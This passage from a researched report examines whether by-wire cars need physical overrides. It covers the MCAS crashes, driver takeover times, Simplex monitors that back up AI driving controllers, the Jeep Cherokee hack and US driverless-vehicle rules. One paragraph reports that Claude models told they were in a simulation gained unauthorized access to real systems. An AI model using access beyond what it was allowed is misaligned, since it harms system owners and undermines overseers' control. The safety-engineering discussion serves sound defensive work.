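times the load. Pulling the elevators up also adds to the load on the screw that moves the stabilizer. Older 737 manuals describe a way to relieve it: let the nose drop for a moment, turn the wheel quickly, then pull up and repeat. The Ethiopian aircraft was too close to the ground for that. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

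About half a minute before the crash, the recorder registered two short electric trim commands, which means the motor was on again. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose for the last time. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots, killing all 157 people on board.

#### How much responsibility lay with the crew

Ethiopia's final report named MCAS as the only probable cause. The BEA agreed that MCAS contributed, but argued that the crew's actions did too. The pilots did not reduce thrust, skipped two checklists that the warnings called for, and used too little electric trim after the first command. In its view, the high speed and insufficient trim made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable. It also noted that the first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience.

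These criticisms explain why the wheel was so hard to turn, but they do not make the design acceptable. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize an unwanted trim command and follow the usual procedure. In its simulator tests, it moved the stabilizer without including the false sensor reading that would cause this in a real flight, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker or the conflicting speed and altitude displays. The NTSB concluded that the crews on all three flights did not react as Boeing had assumed.

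The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (November 2020) replaced the agency's earlier directive and set the conditions for the MAX's return to service. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It acts once for each high-angle event, and it can no longer move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column. These changes reduce the need for the hand wheel, but they did not change its gearing or the effort needed to turn it at high speed.

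### How quickly people take over

A driver who has been supervising a computer has to notice the problem, understand it, and get hands and feet in position before steering or braking. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first action. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

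Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took to take back control from the automation when there was no emergency. They took 4.56 seconds on average if they had only been watching the road, and 6.06 seconds if they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a delay of just 2 seconds takes the car 60 metres.

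| Delay | Seconds | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average across 129 studies | 2.72 | 82 metres |
| Eriksson and Stanton, watching the road | 4.56 | 137 metres |
| Eriksson and Stanton, reading | 6.06 | 182 metres |
| Least notice before an automated lane-keeping system starts to stop the car, without a severe failure | 10 | 300 metres |
| Longest a driver-assistance system may wait before it intervenes, if the driver looks away and ignores every warning | 18 | 540 metres |
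| Eriksson and Stanton, slowest response | 25.7 | 771 metres |

The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 are enough for most drivers to respond, and the car is supposed to stop itself for the rest. But drivers who respond in time can still control the car poorly. In *"Take over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave 32 people in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those given 5 seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse.

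All of these times also start with an alarm. If the computer does not detect its own error, there is no alarm, and the driver has to spot the mistake alone. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this on a test track with 76 drivers. Each driver supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Instructions about the system's limits and reminders to pay attention did not prevent this, and some of those drivers had their hands on the wheel. Many later said they had expected the car to deal with the object.

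The test included only 76 drivers, so the true share could plausibly lie between 18% and 39%. A soft obstacle on a test track may also alarm people less than a real one. Even so, the result shows that gaze and hand sensors can confirm a driver's posture but not their readiness to act.

More recent evidence from public roads supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. They received 3,858 warnings to pay attention and usually responded by nudging the steering wheel within about three seconds. Over time they got better at stopping the warnings before they escalated, and they spent more time on other activities. The nudges register on the same torque sensor that lets a driver override the computer, so an inattentive driver can use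 it to stop the warnings.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a steering column, hydraulic brakes and an employee in the driver's seat whose job was to take over. The NTSB's investigation reconstructed the last seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The sensors detected Herzberg. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path.
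- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognized that a collision was imminent, but it held back from braking for one second.
- **0.2 seconds:** It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator took hold of the steering wheel. The operator braked only after the impact.

Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid hard braking after false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator was relying on the software and looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

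An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 57 metres to stop. The car was about 110 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

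The mechanical controls were fully working, so the crash shows the limit of a physical override when things happen fast. It is weaker evidence about ordinary drivers who are steering for themselves, because their hands and attention are already on the task.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate, which is usually the hardest part. The operator gets less practice as the machine takes over the routine work, yet has to act when something unusual happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens, so the operator may not know what the machine was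 doing when it failed.

The more reliable the automation, the more training its operators may need, because they will rarely practise on the job. Airlines can provide that training in simulators, but nobody offers it to car owners.

Later research supports part of the argument. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing faulty instruments. If the same is true of drivers, they may still know how to steer after years of automated driving but be slower to notice when they need to.

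### Failures that leave time to act

The evidence against the override is strongest for emergencies that last a few seconds, such as a pedestrian in the road, when a person who takes a minute to understand the problem is far too slow. Many failures last long enough to give people that minute. The Lion Air crew who landed safely flew on manual trim for more than an hour, and the Lufthansa crew had time to ask engineers on the ground for advice before switching off the faulty unit.

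Cars can fail slowly too. An automated car may stop on a railway crossing, edge repeatedly towards a flooded road, or fail to move out of the way of a fire engine. At 10 km/h, a car travels only 17 metres while its driver takes 6 seconds to respond. In such cases the driver needs working controls but not quick reactions. An electronic override is enough if the software accepts the command, but if the software caused the problem, the driver may need a way to control the car that bypasses it.

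Drivers can also misuse that path, and in a fast emergency the computer may well make the better choice. A designer could have the software reject a sudden input for a second or two, then accept it if the driver persists. This would still block most panicked swerves, and a driver who has had time to look around could overrule a computer that keeps making the same mistake.

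## AI and remote software with access to the actuators

An AI driving system can give a wrong command even when every sensor, wire and motor works. It learns much of its behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot inspect it line by line as they would a short program. They can, however, put simpler checks between the AI and the actuators. These checks matter more in a by-wire car because the driver may have no mechanical link to the wheels.

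### From a camera image to the road wheels

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a van is parked partly in its lane, 60 metres ahead. Perception software finds the van and the lane lines in the camera and laser-scanner data. Planning software chooses a path that passes the van on the left, usually as a series of points with a speed for each. The motion controller compares the car's position with that path and calculates a steering angle and a braking or driving force. The steering actuator turns the wheels to that angle as fast as its motor can.

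| Stage | What it produces | What a simpler check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Positions of objects and lanes | Run a separate detector, and brake if the AI has missed an obstacle |
| Planning | The requested path | Reject a path that crosses a known obstacle |
| Motion controller | Steering angle, braking and driving force | Cap the angle for the current speed |
| Actuator | Movement of the rack or brake | Limit torque, current and travel |

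The cap on the steering angle needs very little software. At speed *v*, with a distance *L* between the axles, a road-wheel angle δ (in radians) accelerates the car sideways at about

a = v²δ / L

If the designers allow a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and the axles are 3 metres apart, the largest permitted steering angle is about 9/v² radians, where v is the speed in metres per second. This is about 21 degrees at 5 metres per second and 0.6 degrees at 30. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, but it depends on a correct speed reading.

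But 3 m/s² is still enough to take the car out of its lane. With 0.85 metres to spare on each side, it would cross the line in about three-quarters of a second. A much lower cap would prevent that, but it would also stop the car from swerving to avoid a pedestrian.

Werling and colleagues give one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate when a supervising driver can correct it. At that rate, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year with nobody ready to steer would have 300,000 uncorrected failures a year. Cars without a supervising driver therefore need far better perception software, but Werling and colleagues accept that no current system can meet a detection requirement every time.

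### A complex controller with a simple backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a design called Simplex for controllers that nobody can fully verify. It pairs the complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge but switches to the simple one before the vehicle reaches a state from which the simple one could not bring it to safety.

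For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller can just brake. If it reacts after a delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a*, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 15 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop. The AI can therefore steer around the van or slow down while the van is between 60 and 26 metres away. If it does neither, the backup system applies the brakes at 26 metres.

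The backup also has to detect the van without relying on the AI. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a laser-scanner program that groups points by their geometry and involves no machine learning. They can guarantee that it detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. With illustrative values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the program would detect an obstacle 0.9 metres tall from 40 metres away, but one of 0.5 metres only from 20. With the same delay and braking as before, the car could safely drive at 69 km/h if it only had to stop for the taller obstacle, and at 46 km/h if it had to stop for both. The guarantee therefore limits the car's speed.

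Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator with TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and laser data into driving commands. To simulate the network missing a stationary obstacle, they replayed commands it had given on an empty road. They compared the AI alone with two kinds of backup. The older Perception Simplex makes an emergency stop for a missed obstacle even if it is only near the car's lane. The new Synergistic Simplex uses the AI's lane detection to judge whether the obstacle is in the way, and if it is in the next lane, may just release the accelerator instead. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

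| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

Both backups prevented every collision, but the older one nearly always stopped the car even when the obstacle was not in its way. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both backups stopped the car, which ended the run. In a different simulator, the backup could send the obstacle's position to the planning software, and the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

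Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, since the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. The runs were also done in clear weather with no other traffic. Bansal and colleagues rely more on a mathematical proof, which assumes that obstacles are stationary, that the sensors and brakes work, and that lane detection is correct. They say its guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as on a motorway, but not for a pedestrian stepping into the road.

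Using the AI's lane detection also means that a lane error can make the backup fail. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing a crash, a missed obstacle has an 80% chance if there is no backup, and a lane error has a 50% chance of making the new backup fail. If both errors occur at once, the chance of a crash is 90% with no backup, 50% with the older one and 70% with the new one. Bansal and colleagues treat the errors as independent because neither detector uses the other's output. But both outputs come from the same network and the same sensor data, so one fault could cause both errors.

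### Mistakes that pass every check

A car can turn smoothly the wrong way into a one-way street, cross an empty junction on a red light, or stop gently on a railway line. None of these involves excessive force or a collision with a detected obstacle, so the checks described so far would allow them all.

Designers could add a rule for each case, but the check would then have to recognize signs, traffic lights and rails. That usually takes machine learning, which would make the check almost as hard to verify as the AI it monitors. The detector that Bansal and colleagues use detects objects without identifying them, so the backup may brake just as hard for an empty cardboard box as for a child.

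Braking can also be the wrong response. If the detector mistakes spray for an obstacle on a motorway and the car makes an emergency stop, the car behind may crash into it. Making the check more sensitive prevents some collisions and causes others.

A check also misses whatever its specification leaves out. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. ISO 26262 deals with departures from the specification, so if the specification doesn't cover bad road surfaces, the analysis will not produce a safety requirement for them. The AI may then pass every check and still drive into a deep pothole at full speed.

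### One update in a million cars

A bad update can affect every car that installs it. If a million cars are each driven 300 hours a year, or about 3.4% of the time, an average of 34,000 are moving at any moment. If a date error in an update shut down all their steering motors at once, drivers of cars without a steering column would lose steering.

Makers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few cars first. If 1% of the million cars get it, they drive about 8,200 hours a day in total. An error that appears once in 10,000 hours would very probably show up within four days. One that appears once in 10 million hours could take ten years to find, and the maker would have updated the other cars long before then.

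Redundant electronics also offer little protection against an intruder who takes over the computer that issues steering commands, because both channels can receive the same valid-looking command and carry it out. The driver can then resist by force only if the vehicle has a steering column.

Some cars also take commands from outside by design, as in remote-control parking. UN rules limit the distance between the driver and the car to 6 metres. In May 2026 carmakers and suppliers asked for 15 metres, because inaccurate radio ranging leaves only 2 or 3 metres of usable range. By September they had changed their request to 10 metres, or 15 with a direct line of sight, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A person nearby can see the car and stop it, but software enforces the distance limit, so an intruder who has taken over that software could bypass the limit.

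### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of several functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway. They got in through Uconnect, the car's internet-connected entertainment system. The Jeep had a steering column and hydraulic brakes. Greenberg's account in *Wired*, quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015), and a television report by the American broadcaster PBS describe what the researchers could do.

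| Function | What the software reached | What the driver kept |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and transmission | Cut the drive on the highway; could shut off the engine at lower speeds | Could roll down an exit ramp, and got the transmission back by turning the ignition off and on |
| Steering | Could turn the steering wheel, but only in reverse and below a certain speed | Normal steering when driving forwards |
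| Brakes | Could apply or disable them at lower speeds | No effective braking once the researchers had disabled them, even when pumping the pedal |
| Radio, ventilation and wipers | Switched them on | Could not turn the music down |

The steering column still let Greenberg guide the Jeep off the highway, but the hydraulic brakes did not keep it from sliding into a ditch during the low-speed test. In anti-lock brakes, electrically controlled valves between the pedal and the wheels can release pressure that the driver's foot has built up. A hydraulic push-through is therefore a physical override only if software cannot use those valves against the driver.

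NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened the agency's investigation, records how quickly the companies responded. NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July. Two days later, the mobile network provider closed the connection the researchers had used, which protected all affected cars on the network from long-range intrusion at once. On 23 July, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, which owners could install from a USB drive. The update also closed a short-range wireless weakness that the network provider could not fix. NHTSA had no reports of crashes or injuries.

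The update took much longer to reach the cars. About 75% had it by April 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Claims Journal (2016) reported that NHTSA had concluded that the recall closed the opening and that similar radios in Volkswagens, Audis and Bentleys did not expose those cars. The weakness therefore depended on both the radio and how Fiat Chrysler had connected it.

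Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* reports that Miller and Valasek later interfered with a Jeep's steering and braking in more dangerous ways, but Fiat Chrysler pointed out that they needed a computer plugged into the car. Few criminals would have that access to a moving car. The experiment still matters for by-wire design because it shows what an intruder might do after getting past the outer defences.

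### UN rules for security and updates

Two UN regulations now deal with these risks. One of them, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its cyber security management system (its procedures for finding and handling such risks) and approval for each type of vehicle. According to extracts published by the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls, the maker must build "appropriate cyber security measures" into the design and be able to detect and respond to attacks.

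Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval, so they are also responsible for managing risks from their suppliers. This responsibility would cover a supplier's radio like the one in the Jeep. But the regulation does not require a steering or braking path that software cannot reach.

Regulation 156, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, requires makers to tell owners the purpose of a software update, what it changes, how long it should take and which functions may be unavailable in the meantime. If updating while driving might be unsafe, the maker must prevent the car from moving until the update is complete. The owner must also be able to find out whether the installation succeeded. These rules deal with interrupted or badly timed updates. They would not have stopped the 2013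 Infiniti update, which installed correctly but contained an error.

A steering update can also need approval. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) gives the example of new software that affects compliance with Regulation 79. The maker must get its type approval extended before owners can install the software. An update needs no extension if the maker judges that it does not affect compliance, so a mistaken judgement could let a dangerous change through.

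The approved steering software has an identification number, the R79SWIN. Inspectors can check the number in a car against the approval documents. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) lists an August 2025 proposal to update the rules on these numbers. A wider proposal in 2026 would write them into 13 regulations, including those for steering, brakes and automated lane keeping. The approval documents would also state whether the car stores the number.

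In February 2026, OICA doubted that this would add much and warned of circular references between Regulation 156 and the others (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026). The UN's working party discussed the wider proposal in September but did not adopt it. The working party asked to receive the latest changes as an official document at its next session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026).

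The numbers would help because two cars that left the factory identical may run different steering software a year later. After a crash, investigators could identify the approved version and find other cars that have it. But they could not detect an error in approved software from its number, and an intruder who changes the software may be able to leave the number unchanged.

### Language models as machine operators

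General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now operate machines. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes.

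The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

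Results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that in a test by the robotics company XDOF, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot-control systems, but notes that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

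Performance also depends on which stage of the command path the model controls. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. The supervised arrangement leaves room for a simple check between the model and the motors to limit speed and force. However, this check cannot distinguish pouring water into a plant pot from pouring it over an electrical socket at the same speed and force.

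A model can also be mistaken about whether its actions are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because of a misconfigured test. None involved vehicles, but they are a reason to enforce an actuator's limits outside the model, whatever the model has been told about its surroundings.

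### Does the independent path have to be physical?

A physical path is valuable because it works even if nobody foresaw the fault or the attack. A steering column carries the driver's force whether the problem is a bad update, an intruder or an AI that has misread the road. Its designers don't need to list every way into the car's network, and the Jeep hack showed how easily they can miss one.

Supporters of electronics can answer that a backup control path only has to be independent of the software that might go wrong. A small controller could read its own sensor on the steering wheel and drive the steering motor from its own battery, using a short program that no remote update can change. The driver could use a switch to disconnect the main computer and steer through this controller, much like the direct mode in a Boeing 777. An intruder in the main computer could not block this path, and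 the program could be simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

This would give drivers most of the protection of a steering column against bad software. It would still fail if both power supplies or the steering motor failed, and verification would not reveal a mistake in the specification. If the maker can update the backup remotely, an intruder may be able to do the same, but without remote updates, correcting an error means bringing every car to a workshop.

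A separate area on a shared chip, as in Li Auto's cars, provides weaker isolation than a second chip with its own power supply. None of the steer-by-wire makers discussed earlier appears to offer a switch that bypasses the main computer. It is reasonable in principle to claim that electronics can protect against bad software as well as a steering column does, but the claim will remain untested in cars on the road until a maker offers such a switch.

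BMW's automated driving system shows that regulators will accept a safety case built on redundant electronics and statistical evidence. But the system Werling and colleagues describe works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, with a driver available to take over. If nobody on board can drive, a steering column or bypass switch is of little use, so the independent path has to start from another computer. That computer has to be simple enough to verify but capable enough to bring the car to a safe place.

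## Vehicles built without a steering wheel or pedals

Most driverless taxis are ordinary cars with sensors and computers added. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs thousands of Jaguars and Zeekrs that still have a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla's Cybercab and the vehicle from Amazon's Zoox have neither. If their driving software fails, nobody on board can steer or brake, even if the motors and brakes still work.

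The Chinese company Baidu designed its RT6 taxi to run with or without a steering wheel, but its taxi service uses cars that have one. WeRide, another Chinese company, makes a minibus called the Robobus that has no steering wheel or pedals.

### What passengers and remote staff can do

| Vehicle | Controls on board | Passengers | Remote staff | Crew at the roadside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | Steering wheel and pedals | Can ask it to pull over, but may not drive | Answer the software's questions | Can drive it once automated mode is off |
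| Zoox | None | Can ask it to stop, or call staff | Suggest a path for the software to drive | Need the software's help or a tow |
| Tesla Cybercab | None permanently attached | Can at most ask for a stop | Have occasionally driven other Tesla taxis at low speed | Need the software's help or a tow |
| Baidu RT6 | Steering wheel and pedals | Can ask it to stop, or call staff | Can drive it remotely | Can drive it once automated mode is off |

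A passenger may need to stop the car for reasons unrelated to its driving. *Passenger-initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), an industry paper, gives as examples a fire in the cabin, a violent fellow passenger and a collapsing bridge. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* compares the stop feature to the emergency button in a lift, which lets people stop or call for help without controlling the lift.

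A passenger may ask the car to stop at once or to pull over. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in about 7 seconds, but if the nearest safe place to pull over is 600 metres ahead, getting there takes at least 30 seconds. That delay could be dangerous if the car is on fire, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. In both cases, the passenger depends on the software to accept the request and carry it out.

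Remote staff depend on a phone network as well as the software. According to Live in the Future's *NHTSA Killed the Brake Pedal Mandate on Thursday* (2026), Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half work in the Philippines, where the typical delay is 250 milliseconds each way. Sending a picture from the car and receiving a reply therefore takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. This delay is too long for emergency braking but matters little if the assistant only tells a stationary car which lane is open.

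Low staffing becomes a problem when many cars need help at once. If 300 cars send requests simultaneously and each takes two minutes to answer, 70 assistants need almost nine minutes to clear the queue. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but many sent staff a confirmation request first. The backlog left cars standing in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

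Passengers also have to be able to get out once the car has stopped, and car doors can work by wire too, with an electric latch that needs power. In September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 Tesla Model Ys whose outside door handles could stop working when the low-voltage battery was weak. Some parents had to break a window to reach a child. The car has mechanical releases inside, but a small child may not be able to use them. In a taxi with no driver, a mechanical door release may be the only physical override passengers have, so someone new to the car should be able to find it in the dark.

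### Moving a stalled car

A firefighter can get into a stalled Waymo and drive it away, provided the company has released it from automated mode and the car still has power. In a vehicle with no steering wheel, the road wheels stay at the angle they had when the steering failed. If that angle is 20 degrees and the axles are 3 metres apart, a car that people push will follow a circle with a radius of

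3 / tan 20° ≈ 8 metres

A disabled car without a steering wheel may swing across the next lane instead of rolling to the kerb. Its parking brake may also be on, and releasing it usually takes electricity. A crew can lift the wheels onto dollies or winch the car onto a flatbed truck, but both take longer than driving it away.

Live in the Future describes a California law meant to solve part of this problem. Since July 2026, every driverless car must have a two-way voice link, and staff must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. First responders can also send the company a digital boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This should keep working cars away from a fire, but it can't move a car whose computer has crashed inside the boundary.

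Zoox's application for a federal exemption included a plan for dealing with law enforcement, according to the list of supporting documents in NHTSA (2026). A maker could also give crews a detachable controller for moving the car slowly. The controller would help if the driving software alone had failed, but not if the steering motor had no power.

### How American law reached the brake pedal

NHTSA began in March 2022 by revising 13 Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) so that passengers in vehicles without driving controls would have the same crash protection as those in other cars. The rule also legally defined "manually operated driving controls" as those an occupant uses for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of a vehicle's direction or speed. The definition covers only controls within an occupant's reach, whether or not anyone is using them. NHTSA's *Modernization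 of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) repeats it.

A Waymo therefore legally has manual controls, even if nobody touches them, and must meet every rule for cars with drivers. A button used only to request a stop probably does not count as a manual control, because pressing it once is not sustained control. If so, manufacturers could add such a button without having to fit a pedal.

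The 2022 rule did not change the brake standard, which requires a foot control. A manufacturer that wanted to leave out the pedal could apply for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2020 Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle, a small delivery van that carries no people. General Motors applied twice for exemptions for cars without manual controls and withdrew both applications. TTNews' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that GM stopped work on its Origin robotaxi in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty.

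TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that Zoox won a two-year exemption on 30 July 2026 for the maximum of 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), so it could grow almost fiftyfold. PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) notes that it still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides.

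The exemption covers several standards, including those for brakes, lamps, rear visibility and crash protection. The US Department of Transportation says that complying with them would have kept Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. It also gave NHTSA continuing control over the fleet through "Operational Authorizations", which Zoox needs and the agency can widen as the technology matures.

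NHTSA wants to make such exemptions unnecessary. Earlier in 2026 it proposed dropping the gear display requirement for cars without manual controls and changing the rules on windscreens and tyre labels. The brake proposal followed on 26 June. NHTSA also plans changes to the standards for mirrors, lighting, displays and electronic stability control. In July its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency "absolutely" would consider dropping steering wheel requirements for driverless cars, according to TTNews' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis*. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that the federal standards never required an accelerator, so no change is needed there.

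If NHTSA adopts all these changes, makers will no longer need exemptions, so the agency will be unable to attach conditions to them. On the same day as the brake proposal, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have agreed to reporting in return for possible exemptions. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA expected few companies to take part. Until NHTSA writes standards for how automated cars must drive, it will have to rely mainly on investigations and recalls.

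### What the brake proposal would change

The proposal amends Standard 135, the brake rule for cars and other light vehicles. Cars with manual controls would keep their pedals.

| Requirement | With manual controls | Without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brake control | A foot pedal | The part that turns an electronic command into braking, such as a linear actuator |
| Source of the command | The driver | A system on board |
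| Start of the stopping distance | When force reaches the pedal | When the automated system transmits the command |
| Longest stop from 100 km/h | 70 metres with cold brakes, and 89 metres in at least one of two stops with hot brakes | The same |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control; holds by mechanical means alone | On-board activation; holds by mechanical means alone |
| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat |

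The requirement for an on-board command means that a car cannot depend on a phone network to brake. NHTSA rules out a system in which the "braking signal can only be sent from outside the vehicle", in a passage quoted by AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle administrators. A company could apparently still let remote staff apply the brakes, as long as the car can also brake on its own. Automotive Testing Technology International describes the requirement as a strict ban on remote commands, which is broader than the quoted wording.

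NHTSA treats the two starting points for stopping distance as equivalent, which is reasonable because the measurement also leaves out the time a human driver takes to notice a hazard. But a driverless car could pass the test easily and still brake too late. If its software needs an extra half-second to recognize a pedestrian at 100 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres before the measurement begins. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that NHTSA acknowledges this gap and plans separate standards for driving performance.

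The proposal also leaves test engineers without an agreed electronic signal for a panic stop, to replace the measured force of a foot on a pedal. NHTSA would let each maker specify the input. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, an automated car may also apply more brake pressure as its brakes get hot, which could hide how much they have weakened. The article raises the question of whether testers should leave this compensation on. Running the test both ways would show how well the car stops and how much reserve the brakes have left.

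The parking brake must hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing uphill or downhill. For a 2,000-kilogram car, that takes a force of about 3,850 newtons. NHTSA would no longer require the brake to use friction, so a lock in the drivetrain could hold the vehicle instead, but the brake must stay on by mechanical means if the power fails. This keeps a robotaxi without power from rolling downhill, but also makes it harder to push off a railway crossing.

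NHTSA's proposal would require the brake warning light to be visible to passengers so that they could decide whether to use the vehicle. They may want to stop if the light comes on during a trip, but the proposal does not require a way to do so. NHTSA is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should ask for a stop or how the car should respond. It told Jalopnik, for the article *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, that it expects makers to provide some way to ask. The method would probably differ between makers, so a rider who changes companies might have to look for the stop button in a different place.

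### Tesla's self-certification of the Cybercab

Tesla started commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, without waiting for the new rule or applying for an exemption. It told NHTSA that the vehicles met all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit on the day service began. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

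Self-certification is the normal American procedure (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The dispute is over what self-certification can cover. Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls do not apply to a car with no human driver, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. But Standard 135 states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control".

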